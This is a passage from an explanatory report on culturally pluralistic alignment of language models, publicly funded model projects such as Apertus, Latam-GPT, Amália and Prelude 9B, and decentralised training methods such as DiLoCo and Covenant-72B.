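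The researchers also recruited 176 people in India, Brazil and Japan, who saw two responses without knowing their source and chose the one more typical of values in their country. They picked the PLURAL version's response over the original model's 66% of the time. The result was clear in India (72%) and Japan (71%), but not in Brazil (58%). They picked it over the response of a model trained on Community Alignment 57% of the time, and only the Indian result was statistically significant. These figures probably overstate what an ordinary user would notice, because the test used the 36 dilemmas on which the two models' scores differed most.

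A more serious weakness is that the five trained models ended up much alike, preserving only about 18% of the variation between the countries' real profiles. Much of the improvement could therefore come from a shift away from Llama's defaults that all five models shared, with little specific to India or Japan. Supervised fine-tuning on the same data preserved 30%, so the training method is part of the problem. GLOBE is also an imperfect target, since its scores come from middle managers.

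### One steerable model or several combined

PLURAL's tests used a separate model for each country, but one model can learn to answer for many. Xu, Leng and colleagues compared the two approaches in *Self-Pluralising Culture Alignment for Large Language Models* (2024). They had Llama 3 answer about 13,000 questions with no cultural instruction and then as a person from each of 18 countries. Where the answers differed, they trained the model on the country-specific one. A single model trained for all 18 countries scored 67.29 on a scale where 100 means perfect agreement with the World Values Survey. Separate models averaged 66.75, and the original model with a simple instruction scored 66.22.

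The differences are tiny, so separate models offered no clear advantage. This isn't surprising, because all of them learned from the same model's representation of other countries. Separate models are more promising if each community contributes something that the large model lacks.

*Modular Pluralism* (2024), the paper behind the hybrid system of that name, tests such an arrangement. The team fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model six times, on news and social media from the left, centre and right. When a user asks a question, each of these community models writes a comment, and a larger model uses the comments in one of three ways:

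- For an Overton answer, it summarises all of them.
- For a steered answer, it selects the comment that best fits the requested perspective and responds on that basis.
- For a distributional answer, it estimates the probability of each option once per comment, and the system averages the estimates with weights such as each community's share of the population.

The larger model can be a closed commercial one, as long as its maker reveals the probabilities of its answers. A community can therefore add its own model without retraining anything else.

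On survey questions from around the world, the system's answers matched national opinion 14.9% better on average. The gain was largest for the United States (25.8%) and smallest for Nigeria (9.3%), as expected given that the sources were mostly American. With the base version of Llama 2 13B, the match with Nigerian opinion got slightly worse. Adding a model trained on descriptions of African culture improved the match with Nigeria and Kenya by 6.7%, and adding one for Asian culture improved the match with Japan and India by 5.2%. Results for other countries stayed about the same.

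Communities don't control the final answer, however. On average, the larger model's response reflected only about half of their comments, and a third of its sentences contained material from none of them. Whoever runs the system also chooses the weights and which communities to admit. *Modular Pluralism* acknowledges that a hateful group could train a model too. The extra computation is small relative to a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, but adding six 7-billion-parameter models to a 13-billion-parameter one would more than triple the system's size.

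*Beyond Monoliths* (Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues, 2025) goes further and proposes choosing among thousands of existing models. In this "expert orchestration", independent judge models rate other models on qualities such as accuracy, legality and bias. A router then uses the user's priorities to send each request to the most suitable model. A small laboratory could win users in one field without building a general assistant. Several of the paper's authors work at Martian, a company that develops routers.

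Part of their argument rests on Condorcet's jury theorem, which shows that a large group of fairly reliable judges is almost certain to reach the right verdict by majority vote. The theorem requires the judges' errors to be independent, but the errors of leading models are strongly correlated, so majority voting would help them much less. Routing could still work well where specialist models differ. It would spread power, but it would also shift some to the router's owner, who would decide which models people see. For that reason, a public router might be worth building, even for a country that can't afford a frontier model.

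### Countries as stand-ins for cultures

Most of this research treats a country as a culture, mainly because surveys are organised that way. For example, *Demographic Pluralism* (2026), a method for predicting the distribution of opinions without retraining a model, uses a test set of 28,763 country-question pairs. Language is no better a substitute for culture, since English speakers don't share one set of values and, as *Self-Pluralising Culture Alignment for Large Language Models* notes, Nordic culture exists in several languages.

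Survey answers differ somewhat by country. In PLURAL's source data, a simple program using all of a person's answers could identify which of five countries they came from 89% of the time. But many small differences can add up to a reliable guess even if the populations overlap on every question. The Meta survey found wide disagreement within each of its five countries.

The choice of unit can also bring back the problem of pooling. Xu and colleagues represented each country by its most common answer to each question. If 60% of a country prefers A, a model that matches this target perfectly always answers A, and the preferences of the other 40% are lost as they would be in a global average. Researchers can use smaller groups. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* lists one dataset that divides Americans into four groups by party and religious attendance. But using smaller groups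 requires more data, and people belong to several groups at once.

Steering by nationality can also produce bad advice based on a caricature. A Japanese user who wants to leave an employer isn't helped by being told to stay loyal because that is typical of Japan. Such advice might still do well in an evaluation like PLURAL's, where evaluators judged which response was more typical of their country and one praised an answer as "quintessentially Indian". The safest approach is probably to steer only when users ask, and to give what they say about themselves priority over survey data about their compatriots. This protects individuals but leaves the default unchanged for everyone who doesn't ask.

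### Values that conflict with rights

Representing people's values faithfully means including views that many people consider wrong. If a survey respondent thought that bribery was justifiable, or that men had more right to a job than women, PLURAL contains responses that defend those positions. Agarwal and colleagues chose to keep these responses and let others decide how to use them. After training, their models' scores on gender equality hardly moved towards national scores. The researchers suspect that Llama's earlier safety training limited the change, since matching some countries more closely would have meant endorsing unequal rights.

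The people whose rights are at stake belong to the cultures concerned, which counts against calling this resistance a Western company's imposition on those cultures. If a woman's husband opposes her taking a job, giving her the majority's view as advice would favour one side of a dispute within her own country, as it would with the gay teenager in Amman.

Pluralism therefore needs limits, most clearly where acting on one person's values would remove another person's basic choices. The case for limits is much weaker on questions such as how formally to address an elder or how much to save for a wedding, where a model can follow local custom without harming anyone. Sorensen and colleagues suggest restricting a distributional model to reasonable answers, as in Overton pluralism, to exclude common but harmful views. Developers can consult the public about which answers are reasonable, but a majority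 vote is a poor way to decide questions about rights that protect a minority.

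## What have public and cooperative projects built?

Universities, governments and research collaborations have trained their own language models since at least 2022. These projects show what developers outside the large firms can afford to build, and how far they have tried to give their models particular values.

Of the five projects in the table, BLOOM, Apertus and Prelude trained their models from scratch. Latam-GPT and Amália each continued training a model built by others, so their token counts cover only the text they added.

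| | BLOOM | Apertus | Latam-GPT | Amália | Prelude 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 2022 | September 2025 | February 2026 | March 2026 | December 2026 |
| Builder | BigScience, an international collaboration | Two Swiss universities and a supercomputing centre | Chile's national AI centre, with partners in 15 countries | Portuguese universities and research institutes | OpenEuroLLM, a European consortium |
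| Parameters | 176 billion | 8 and 70 billion | 70 billion | 9 billion | 9 billion |
| Tokens | 366 billion | 15 trillion | 300 billion | 107 billion | about 10 trillion |
| Languages | 46 | 1,811 | Spanish, Portuguese, English | European languages, chiefly for Portuguese | 35 |
| Data mix | Many languages, plus code | About 40% not English | Regional texts, used with permission | 5% from Portugal's web archive | 80% English, mathematics and code |
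| Hardware | 384 Nvidia A100 chips | Up to 4,096 chips | Amazon's cloud | 256 H100 chips | 1,024 A100 chips |
| Cost | $0.7 million (estimate) | $11 million (estimate) | $550,000 plus cloud credits | $52,000 (estimate) | $0.9 million (estimate) |
| Openness | Parameters and code | Fully open | Parameters, under Meta's licence | Fully open | Fully open, with some data to follow |

The estimates cover only computing, priced at $2 per hour for an H100 chip. The estimate for Amália uses the team's own figure for chip hours, and the other three assume that training ran at the same speed as the small Olmo 3 run.

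### BLOOM

BigScience used a French public supercomputer to train BLOOM, a model about as large as OpenAI's GPT-3. *BLOOM* (2022) lists its many contributors by task, with separate groups for model design, engineering and evaluation. BigScience also trained a smaller version with 7 billion parameters on 1.5 terabytes of text in 46 languages, according to *Advancing Equitable AI* (2025).

BLOOM's design was soon outdated. It was trained on about two tokens per parameter, because developers at the time used most of their computation to make models larger. Later work showed that a smaller model trained on far more text usually does better, and Prelude was trained on about 1,100 tokens per parameter. BLOOM's size also made it hard to use. At two bytes per parameter, its weights fill 352 gigabytes, more than four 80-gigabyte chips can hold, so few of the communities whose languages it covered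 could run it themselves.

### Apertus

The Swiss team wanted a model that public bodies could use without legal worries. It excluded websites whose owners had opted out of AI crawling as of January 2025, including copies of their pages made before they opted out. It also used the Goldfish objective, which leaves about 2% of the tokens out of the training signal, to keep the model from memorizing whole passages.

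The legal rules reduced quality somewhat, though the size of the effect is uncertain. Hernández-Cano and colleagues fine-tuned an unfinished version of the small model with and without examples that had unsuitable licences. Removing these examples lowered the average score on 13 tests from 0.443 to 0.417. About three quarters of that loss came from one test of general knowledge, which fell from 0.513 to 0.253. Guessing would score 0.25 on its four-option questions, so the model may have lost the expected answer format rather than the knowledge.

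Before post-training, the large Apertus averaged 67.5% on six tests of language understanding, level with the 67.3% for Meta's Llama 3.1 of the same size, which had come out more than a year earlier, and below the 69.8% for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. It does less well as an assistant. According to Swissinfo's *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, the first version was well behind similar open-weight models in programming, mathematics and reasoning in the team's own results. Federico Magnolfi of Artificialy, a Swiss company that builds products on Apertus, thinks it was about two years behind the best American models when it launched.

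The team has kept updating Apertus, which matters because a model that nobody updates soon falls out of use. The supercomputing centre CSCS released version 1.5 with the two universities on 24 July 2026 and plans regular updates (CSCS, 2026). Swiss AI's *Apertus v1.5 8B* describes it as a continuation of the first version, with the large model trained on 2 trillion more tokens and the small one on 4 trillion more. Version 1.5 can process images and audio, and can reason before it answers. Version 2.0 is due in 2027. Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, says in EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026) that the project aims to give organisations a trustworthy model to build on, not to compete with private frontier models.

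### Prelude 9B

OpenEuroLLM, a consortium of universities and companies from across Europe, released Prelude on 3 December 2026 as the first of a family of models. Its training data is less distinctively European than the consortium's membership might suggest. OpenEuroLLM's *Prelude 9B* gives the mix as 80% English, mathematics and code, with the other languages sharing the remaining 20%. That leaves about 2 trillion tokens for 34 languages, or 59 billion each if divided equally. Apertus had about 6 trillion tokens in languages other than English. One of Prelude's sources, MultiSynt/MT, also appears to consist of machine translations.

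Such a mix makes sense because English has the most high-quality text, and mathematics and code help a model with reasoning in any language. The consortium also built its own tokeniser for European languages, which should reduce the computing needed to process text in them. It reports that Prelude ranks among the strongest of the open models it compared on multilingual tests. But many of Prelude's texts come from public collections that other developers also use, so European development has not by itself made the data very different.

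No one has chosen Prelude's values yet either, because the released model has had no post-training. It doesn't refuse anything, and if a text begins like a trade union's pamphlet, the model will probably continue it like one. OpenEuroLLM expected to release a post-trained version within weeks. That version's values will depend heavily on whose answers it learns from.

The release is unusually open and includes the parameters, training code, logs, intermediate versions and most of the data. The data for the annealing phase, the last part of pretraining, had not yet been released. This gap is important because in the *Alignment Pretraining* experiment, examples in the last 1% of training changed a model's behaviour almost as much as examples throughout training.

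Lupa.cz, a Czech technology site, puts the project's budget at around 860 million Czech crowns, or roughly $40 million, mostly from public grants. The estimated $0.9 million for Prelude's computing would be about 2% of that. The budget also has to cover staff, data, failed experiments and future models, so the computing cost of a single run is a poor guide to the cost of becoming a model builder.

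### Latam-GPT

Chile's National Centre for Artificial Intelligence (CENIA) launched Latam-GPT on 10 February 2026. Its director, Álvaro Soto, told Diario Financiero's *Esta semana debuta LatamGPT, el primer modelo de lenguaje creado en Chile* that only 2% to 3% of the information in existing models comes from Latin America, which has about 8% of the world's people. Around 70 organisations took part, many by contributing libraries, historical archives and academic collections. According to Computer Weekly's *Latam-GPT*, CENIA obtained the texts under explicit permissions and licences. Collecting texts this way is slower than crawling the web, but it can provide material that no crawler would find.

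Latam-GPT's data collection and training took place in the region, but its weights began as Meta's Llama 3.1, as vgaraujov points out in *Local Knowledge at a Price*. Some reports nonetheless described the model as built entirely in the region. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, so the 300 billion from CENIA make up roughly 2% of all the text used to train the model, too little to make its training data mainly Latin American. A small share can still matter, since 6,400 news articles were enough to change a Llama model's output about Chinese politics in an experiment by Waight and colleagues.

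Starting from Llama made the project affordable. Florez (2026), in *LatamGPT*, calculated that training a 70-billion-parameter model from scratch on 2 trillion tokens would take 39 days on 128 of Nvidia's H200 chips, whereas training Llama on the 300 billion added tokens would take six. Both times are too short, because they require each chip to perform almost 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, about twice its top speed in the 16-bit arithmetic usually used for training, but the ratio between them is sound. In La Opinión's *Lanzan Latam-GPT* (2026), Amazon's representative said his company had helped cut the training time from 25 days to nine.

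The project accepts some weaknesses. Rodrigo Durán, CENIA's manager, said in La Tercera's *LatamGPT* that the model is worse than others at complex reasoning but more accurate about Latin American culture, literature and public policy. In El Español's *Latam GPT se hace realidad* (2026), he called Indigenous languages an ethical and technical priority but left them for later versions. The delay is understandable on such a budget, although speakers of Quechua or Mapudungun have more reason than Spanish speakers to complain about existing models.

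The project aims for technological sovereignty but depends on three American companies. Meta supplied the original weights, and Featherless' *Llama 3.1 70B LatamGPT SFT 1.0* (2026) lists Meta's licence for the finished weights. Amazon supplied the computing for training. According to TeleSemana's *Microsoft aportará US$250.000 en créditos de Azure* (2026), the model now runs on Microsoft's cloud, and Microsoft will contribute $250,000 in credits up to February 2027. The University of Tarapacá, in northern Chile, has spent about $5 million on a cluster of H200 chips for training future versions. This would end the reliance on rented computers, though the chips come from Nvidia, another American company.

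### Smaller adaptations

Portugal's Amália shows what a government can build with very little computation. Simplício, Vinagre and colleagues (2026), in *AMALIA Technical Report*, started from EuroLLM-9B, an earlier European model, because existing models tend to treat Portuguese as Brazilian. (A train is a *comboio* in Lisbon and a *trem* in São Paulo.) They took 195 terabytes of raw files from Arquivo.pt, the national web archive, and removed Brazilian sites, duplicates and poor text. That left 5.8 billion tokens, which they mixed with about 100 billion from other sources. Portugal has only ten million people, so the amount of text it has online is limited, and buying more chips would not increase it.

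Pretraining Amália took 80 hours on 256 H100 chips, and the two stages of post-training took 88 hours on 64. The team reports that it matches similar open models on most translated tests and beats them on tests written for European Portuguese. However, collections entirely in Portuguese made up only about 17% of the fine-tuning tokens, and Google's Gemma generated many of the answers in them. The team prepared 356 examples by hand. Models from Alibaba and DeepSeek supplied some of the other post-training data. Amália therefore learned to write European Portuguese partly from the output of an American model, which may affect the opinions it expresses more than its spelling.

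Other groups have taken similar routes. The University of the Basque Country trained Llama 3.1 further on Basque text to make Latxa, and Featherless' *Latxa Llama 3.1 70B Instruct v2* (2026) reports that it does better than Llama on tests in Basque. AI Singapore, a national programme, adapts several existing models to Southeast Asian languages under the name SEA-LION. One version uses Apertus, a publicly funded Swiss model that AI Singapore could build on without asking Switzerland for anything. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore told Swissinfo that his team chose Apertus because researchers can see exactly which data went into it, but added that full openness rules out some data and so lowers performance.

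India's government-funded BharatGen project trained Param 1 from scratch. A quarter of the model's training data is in Indian languages, a larger share than all the smaller languages in Prelude's data combined. But Param 1 is less than a third of Prelude's size.

### The gap in computation

A common estimate of the computation needed to train a model is

FLOP = 6 × parameters × tokens.

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to predict the token and four to work out how the parameters should change. Prelude has 9 billion parameters and was trained on 10 trillion tokens, so its training took about 6 × (9 × 10⁹) × 10¹³, or 5.4 × 10²³, operations. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, took 5 × 10²⁶.

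| Training run | FLOP | How many times larger Grok 4 is |
|---|---|---|
| Amália, added pretraining | 5.8 × 10²¹ | 86,000 |
| Latam-GPT, added pretraining | 1.3 × 10²³ | 4,000 |
| BLOOM | 3.9 × 10²³ | 1,300 |
| Prelude 9B | 5.4 × 10²³ | 930 |
| Apertus 70B, first version | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 80 |

The comparison is rough because xAI has not published its figure and the formula leaves out post-training, which can take a lot of computation in frontier models. The ratios probably understate the gap with the frontier at the end of 2026, since Grok 4 is no longer the newest model. One more fourfold increase, the usual growth in a year, would make the frontier run 3,700 times as large as Prelude's.

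Prelude used only about 40% more computation than BLOOM, although it came four years later. Apertus used nearly 12 times as much as Prelude. The size of the gap therefore varies among publicly funded projects, depending on how much of a supercomputer each may use and for how long. Oleg Lavrovsky, who leads the Apertus community, concedes that people argue about Apertus's share of Switzerland's public computing. At the speed of the small Olmo run, a model on the scale of Grok 4 would cost about $860 million to train, more than 20 times OpenEuroLLM's whole budget.

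Privately funded European developers haven't closed the gap either. Mistral is the continent's best-known developer, and its Medium 3.5 was 19 points below OpenAI's best model on the Epoch Capabilities Index in April 2026. A public project that ended up a year or two behind the leaders would be in a similar position to a respected private developer.

### Can cheaper methods make up the difference?

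Training a model of a given quality gets cheaper as chips and methods improve. Suppose the same money bought three times as much useful computation each year. After six years it would buy 729 times as much, and a project with Prelude's budget could match a run the size of Grok 4 soon after that. By then the large firms would have moved on to larger runs, since they benefit from the same improvements and keep spending more.

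Falling costs are more useful for tasks with a fixed standard. A model that translates residence permits correctly remains adequate even after another model learns to prove theorems. A public project has to meet that standard only once, and doing so costs less each year. But users' expectations also rise. People who have used a chatbot that can book their flights may not be satisfied with one that only answers questions.

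Adapting an open-weight model avoids most of the cost of training one from scratch. Including Llama 3.1's training on 15 trillion tokens, Latam-GPT took about 50 times as much computation as CENIA paid for. But the developer has to start from an older model. Llama 3.1 was released in July 2024, more than a year and a half before Latam-GPT was launched. CENIA could have done better with a newer base, and will need one for later versions to keep up.

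Early results suggest that specialising in local knowledge may not be enough to beat larger models. *Leveraging Wikidata for Geographically Informed Sociocultural Bias Dataset Creation* (Karmim, Pino and colleagues, 2026) presents over 23,000 multiple-choice questions about 20 Latin American countries, based on Wikipedia articles that sociologists helped to select. The questions cover matters such as which Mexican state a dish comes from. PatagonIA, a model specialised in Chilean Spanish, answered 82.0% of the Spanish-language questions correctly, while Mistral's large model, which has no such specialisation, answered 85.4% correctly.

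Part of the explanation may be that Wikipedia is in every developer's training data, so the test favours general models. A regional archive should help more with facts that Wikipedia lacks. All the models also did better on facts about Spain than on facts about Latin America, which supports the complaint behind Latam-GPT but doesn't show that a regional model would fix the problem. The paper describes Latam-GPT but doesn't report a score for it. For now, the clearest way to judge CENIA's training is to compare its model with the Llama version it started from, as vgaraujov proposes. The official launch didn't include that comparison.

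### Do people use them?

Apertus has the best usage figures. Users had downloaded it more than four million times by its first anniversary, and Lavrovsky knew of at least 70 deployments outside the project and over a hundred derived models. Downloads are a weak measure of use because one programmer can download a model many times, and an afternoon's trial counts as much as a hospital's reliance on it. Seventy deployments is modest next to ChatGPT's billion users, although there are surely others Lavrovsky hasn't heard about.

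The canton of Ticino is moving its automatic translation of administrative documents to Apertus. The model suits the canton's migration office, which handles personal papers in many languages and can't easily send them to a foreign company. Artificialy, which works on such projects, says it often prefers Apertus on its merits for translation between Swiss languages. Artificialy has an interest in selling Apertus-based services, and so a reason to praise the model, but it could also choose other models.

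Liip, a Zurich digital agency, came to a different conclusion after testing Apertus in ZüriCityGPT, which answers residents' questions about the city, and has not used the model for clients. Liip cares most about faithfulness, meaning that the retrieved sources should support every part of an answer, and even version 1.5 of Apertus still trails commercial models on this. The software around the model also contributes to some errors. In one test, the system gave a wrong figure for Zurich's population partly because its search component had picked an outdated source. A public project that releases only a model leaves others to provide this software.

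Ordinary people also need somewhere to use a model. Public AI offers a standalone chat with Apertus 1.5 (*With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland*, 2026), while Latam-GPT launched without a public chat because CENIA lacked the computers to serve millions. Microsoft estimates that 24% of working-age Chileans and 20% of working-age Brazilians used AI in the second quarter of 2026, but hardly any of them can have used Latam-GPT.

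Microsoft's $250,000 in credits could keep about ten copies of a model the size of the 70-billion-parameter Apertus running for the four months until the end of February. This assumes four chips per copy, as in Swiss AI's instructions for running Apertus, and a price of $2 per chip-hour, or $192 a day for each copy. That is enough for schools and ministries to try such a model, but a service for a whole continent would need a running budget many times larger, renewed every year.

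### Has anyone measured their values?

Of these projects, Apertus has done the most to choose its values openly. Hernández-Cano and colleagues asked 163 Swiss residents whether chatbots should follow each article of the Swiss AI Charter. Among answers that took a side, an average of 97.3% were in favour. Such agreement is easy to get for principles like giving clear and accurate answers or preventing harm. The respondents liked the article on resolving value conflicts too, but approving of a principle for handling conflicts is different from agreeing on how to settle one. (Who should write such a charter in the first place is a question of governance.)

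The survey tested the charter, not the model. Alibaba's Qwen 3 was the judge that applied the charter, so training relied on a Chinese model's interpretation of Swiss values. Checking whether this worked would require asking the finished model controversial questions and having Swiss people judge the answers. For version 1.5, Swiss AI lists tests of stereotypes and cultural knowledge, including one about Switzerland, but leaves the results for a later report.

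Swissinfo's *Swiss AI shows bias despite transparency efforts* concludes that Apertus repeats the gender and ethnic biases of larger commercial models. When asked to describe a single person who works in engineering and plays video games, Apertus produced a thirty-year-old man from Zurich. That answer alone proves little, because most people who fit the description may well be men.

The other projects have mostly tested language and knowledge. OpenEuroLLM's list of tests for Prelude covers comprehension, grammar and school subjects. Amália's new tests include 70 sentences in which a model must choose between European and Brazilian wording, and questions from Portuguese school exams. LatamQA's questions cover dishes, festivals and slang. A model could do well on all of these tests and still give advice based on Californian norms when someone asks about caring for an elderly parent.

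The exception is India, where *Fluent but Foreign* measured models' values and found, discouragingly, that Indian models were no closer to Indian opinion than global ones. That result may not carry over to Latam-GPT or Apertus, which have more parameters and, in Latam-GPT's case, used untranslated regional texts. But it is a good reason not to infer a model's values from where it was built.

Testing the others would take few resources, because researchers can compare open models before and after a stage of training. They could put the same survey questions, in many wordings, to Latam-GPT and Llama 3.1 and see whether CENIA's texts moved the answers towards those of Chileans or Brazilians. They would have to allow for the difference in post-training. They could test Apertus more closely, because its makers published the intermediate versions and the code. They could compare the model just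 before and just after the charter training, or repeat that stage with a charter from another country and see whether the answers change.

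## Can many independent parties train one model together?

The public projects each trained on a single supercomputer or rented cluster, and even the largest run fell far short of frontier scale. Another option is to combine computers that many people and institutions already own. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) distinguish distributed training, in which one organisation coordinates a run across several sites, from decentralised training, in which a community supplies the computers without a central coordinator. They knew of no fully decentralised training system, and the open runs since then have also had an organiser.

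### Why training normally stays in one data centre

In ordinary training, many groups of chips each hold a copy of the model and process a different part of a batch of text. Each group calculates how the parameters should change, and the groups then average their changes so every copy is identical before the next batch. The chips do this several times a second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. Machines in a data centre can do this because the links between them carry tens of gigabytes a second.

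An internet connection is far slower. With 10 billion parameters at two bytes each, a participant has to send 20 gigabytes at every step, which takes almost 27 minutes at 100 megabits per second. Training on a trillion tokens in batches of 8.4 million takes about 119,000 steps, so sending alone would take six years. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates the total at 5,000 years for a model with 671 billion parameters and a typical home upload speed.

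Waiting for everyone at each step also makes training fragile. Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips and had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Meta could restart from a saved copy because it owned all the chips. A network of volunteers, some of whom leave every few minutes, would spend most of its time restarting.

### DiLoCo: communicating less often

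Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, proposed the method behind most of the recent runs. They work at Google DeepMind, and the name stands for distributed low-communication training. It goes as follows:

1. Every participant starts with the same copy of the model and its own share of the text.
2. Each one trains its copy alone for a few hundred steps.
3. Each one subtracts its new parameters from the old ones, and the participants average these differences.
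4. An outer update applies the average to the shared model. It includes momentum, meaning that it also continues partly in the direction of earlier rounds.
5. Everyone receives the new shared model and starts again.

Suppose one parameter starts at 1.00 and two participants end their local steps at 1.04 and 1.10. The average change is +0.07, so plain averaging would set it to 1.07. If the parameter also rose in earlier rounds, momentum pushes it a little higher.

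The table shows the effect on the 10-billion-parameter example. In the last row, each number is also compressed from 16 bits to 4.

| Method | Sent each time | Sending time per training step | Sending time for the whole run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronise every step | 20 GB | 1,600 seconds | 6 years |
| Synchronise every 500 steps | 20 GB | 3.2 seconds | 4.4 days |
| The same, with 4-bit numbers | 5 GB | 0.8 seconds | 1.1 days |

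These times are averages. *Eager Updates For Overlapped Communication and Computation in DiLoCo* (2025) explains that DiLoCo synchronises less often than ordinary training but sends as much data each time. After 500 steps, a participant would still need 27 minutes to send its data, or about 7 with compression. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, sends the model in pieces while training continues, so the chips don't have to stand idle.

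Training apart for 500 steps could have made the model much worse, but in small tests it didn't. With eight participants and a model of 150 million parameters, Douillard and colleagues reached a perplexity of 15.02, compared with 15.30 for ordinary training on the same amount of data. (Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better.)

The number of participants matters more. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) synchronised copies of a model every 30 steps in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* and compared the prediction error with that of ordinary training. With eight copies, the error was 3.9% higher at 35 million parameters and 1.1% higher at 2.4 billion. With two copies, DiLoCo did slightly better than ordinary training at 2.4, 4 and 10 billion parameters.

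Epoch AI calculates from these results that the 1% higher error from using eight copies instead of one is like losing a third of the computation. If the trend continued to 10,000 participants, they would need six times as much computation as a data centre for the same quality, though this extrapolates far beyond eight copies.

### What the arithmetic leaves out

Memory is an obstacle as well as bandwidth. With DiLoCo, every participant has to hold and train the whole model, as Toth and Oprisa (2026) point out in *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain*. Training usually takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, because the program stores several other numbers alongside each one. A model with 10 billion parameters therefore needs about 160 gigabytes, while a gaming card such as Nvidia's RTX 4090 has 24.

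*Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) gets round this by splitting the model. The team, who work at Pluralis Research, trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model called Pluralis-8B over the internet. They divided its 32 layers into seven stages, and each machine held only one stage. Machines then have to send each other intermediate results for every piece of text. Without compression, one such transfer would be 671 megabits, which takes over three seconds on a 200-megabit-per-second connection. The team designed the layers so that about 51 numbers per token carry the information that would normally take 5,120, which makes the transfer about 100 times smaller. Splitting works better as models grow, because doubling a model's width doubles the traffic between stages but quadruples the computation in each.

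Toth and Oprisa propose giving each part of the model its own training goal, so that a machine can train one part without constant messages from the rest. Their experiments are tiny, and in simulation the results got much worse when fewer than about 60% of updates arrived in time.

Participants' machines also differ in speed, and people switch them off. During the Pluralis run, machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. The software sent more work to fast machines and skipped missing ones. In smaller tests, Avraham and colleagues found that training suffered only when fewer than about 85% of machines took part in the averaging.

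Some participants may also cheat, especially if the project pays them. One could copy another's work or deliberately send damaging updates. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence used in a training run that anyone could join. A program called a validator tests how well the model predicts a small sample of text with and without a participant's update, and uses the score to decide which updates to include. An update that helps more on other text than on the text assigned to that participant gets a negative score, because the participant probably didn't do the assigned work. This method should catch participants who skip their assigned work, but a subtle change to the model's opinions might barely affect its predictions and so pass the test.

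### What the runs have produced

The four main pretraining runs over the internet differ in who could take part. The computation figures for Consilience and Covenant-72B assume six operations per parameter per token. MMLU is a general-knowledge test with four options per question. The scores come from Lidin and colleagues, who tested all the models except Pluralis-8B with the same software.

| | INTELLECT-1 | Consilience | Covenant-72B | Pluralis-8B |
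|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organiser | Prime Intellect | Nous Research, on its Psyche network | Covenant AI | Pluralis Research |
| Year | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2026 |
| Parameters | 10 billion | 40 billion | 72 billion | 8.6 billion |
| Tokens | 1 trillion | 1.2 trillion | 1.1 trillion | 0.5 trillion |
| Participants | Approved only, up to 14 sites at once | Approved only | Open, at least 70 in total | Open, 330 machines in total |
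| Hardware | Data-centre chips | Not listed | At least eight B200 chips each | Mostly consumer cards |
| FLOP | 6 × 10²² | 2.9 × 10²³ | 4.8 × 10²³ | 3.1 × 10²² |
| MMLU | 32.7% | 24.2% | 67.1% | Not tested |

Consilience did no better than guessing, although the score is for a version from its first run and training has continued. Covenant-72B is the strongest of the group. It roughly matched Meta's similarly sized Llama 2 on MMLU, where Llama 2 scored 65.6%, but did worse on a test of everyday situations (80.6% against 84.3%). Llama 2 trained on nearly twice as many tokens, but it came out in July 2023, more than two and a half years before Covenant AI's report. The comparison therefore shows that the method works, but not that the model is competitive.

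Covenant-72B also greatly reduced communication. From each block of 4,096 numbers, a participant sent only the 64 largest changes, using 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position. This took 896 bits instead of 131,072, or 146 times less. Participants saved what they had left out and added it to later rounds. Lidin and colleagues report 70 seconds of communication after every 20 minutes of computing, whereas INTELLECT-1 needed about 8 minutes after every 38. The 70 seconds is hard to reconcile with the link speeds they give, because each compressed update is still about 2 gigabytes, and downloading 19 of them at 500 megabits per second would take ten minutes. Participants may have had several such links each.

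Independent evidence is scarce. Epoch AI estimates, using results that developers reported, that INTELLECT-1 would score around 98 on its Capabilities Index, where GPT-5 scores 150. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that used a similar amount of computation scores about the same, so training INTELLECT-1 didn't waste much computation. However, INTELLECT-1 is nearly seven times as large as the Qwen model and costs more to run.

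INTELLECT-2, a different kind of project, raises more serious doubts. Prime Intellect took QwQ-32B, a finished Alibaba model, and gave it further reinforcement learning with the help of more than 800 machines. Such training suits a loose network because most of the work is generating answers, which machines can do separately with a slightly outdated copy of the model. However, Kryś and colleagues cite tests by Hochlehnert and others in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than QwQ-32B. They add that the cause may be reinforcement learning methods in general and not the network. Prime Intellect used a centralised cluster for INTELLECT-3, a larger run of the same kind.

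Pluralis-8B is the best test of training on ordinary people's hardware. The network processed 63% as many tokens per unit of rated chip speed as a data centre would, and the team reports that the model learned almost as well as one trained centrally. But the network was small. Based on the reported throughput and efficiency, its machines together had the rated speed of about 41 H100 chips. A data centre could have done the same work in the same 40 days with about 26 H100s, which would cost roughly $50,000 at $2 per chip-hour. More hardware was available, but the organisers capped the number of contributors at 60 at a time, and only 208 of the 612 internet addresses that tried to join got in.

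### How far could it scale?

Covenant-72B was trained with slightly more computation than BLOOM and slightly less than OpenEuroLLM's Prelude. Apertus used 13 times as much as Covenant-72B, and Grok 4 used about 1,000 times as much.

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralised runs had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. If both trends held, decentralised training would catch up in five and a half years, after the end of the decade. The two runs of 2026 don't continue the trend, since even Covenant-72B falls within the range Epoch AI gave for earlier runs. However, two runs are too few to show that growth has slowed.

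Epoch AI thinks that bandwidth won't be the limit, because developers haven't yet combined all the known ways of saving it. The harder problem is collecting enough chips. Two earlier networks suggest how many people might contribute:

- **Folding@home** lets volunteers simulate proteins on their own computers. At its peak it could have performed about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, roughly what frontier models of GPT-4's generation needed.
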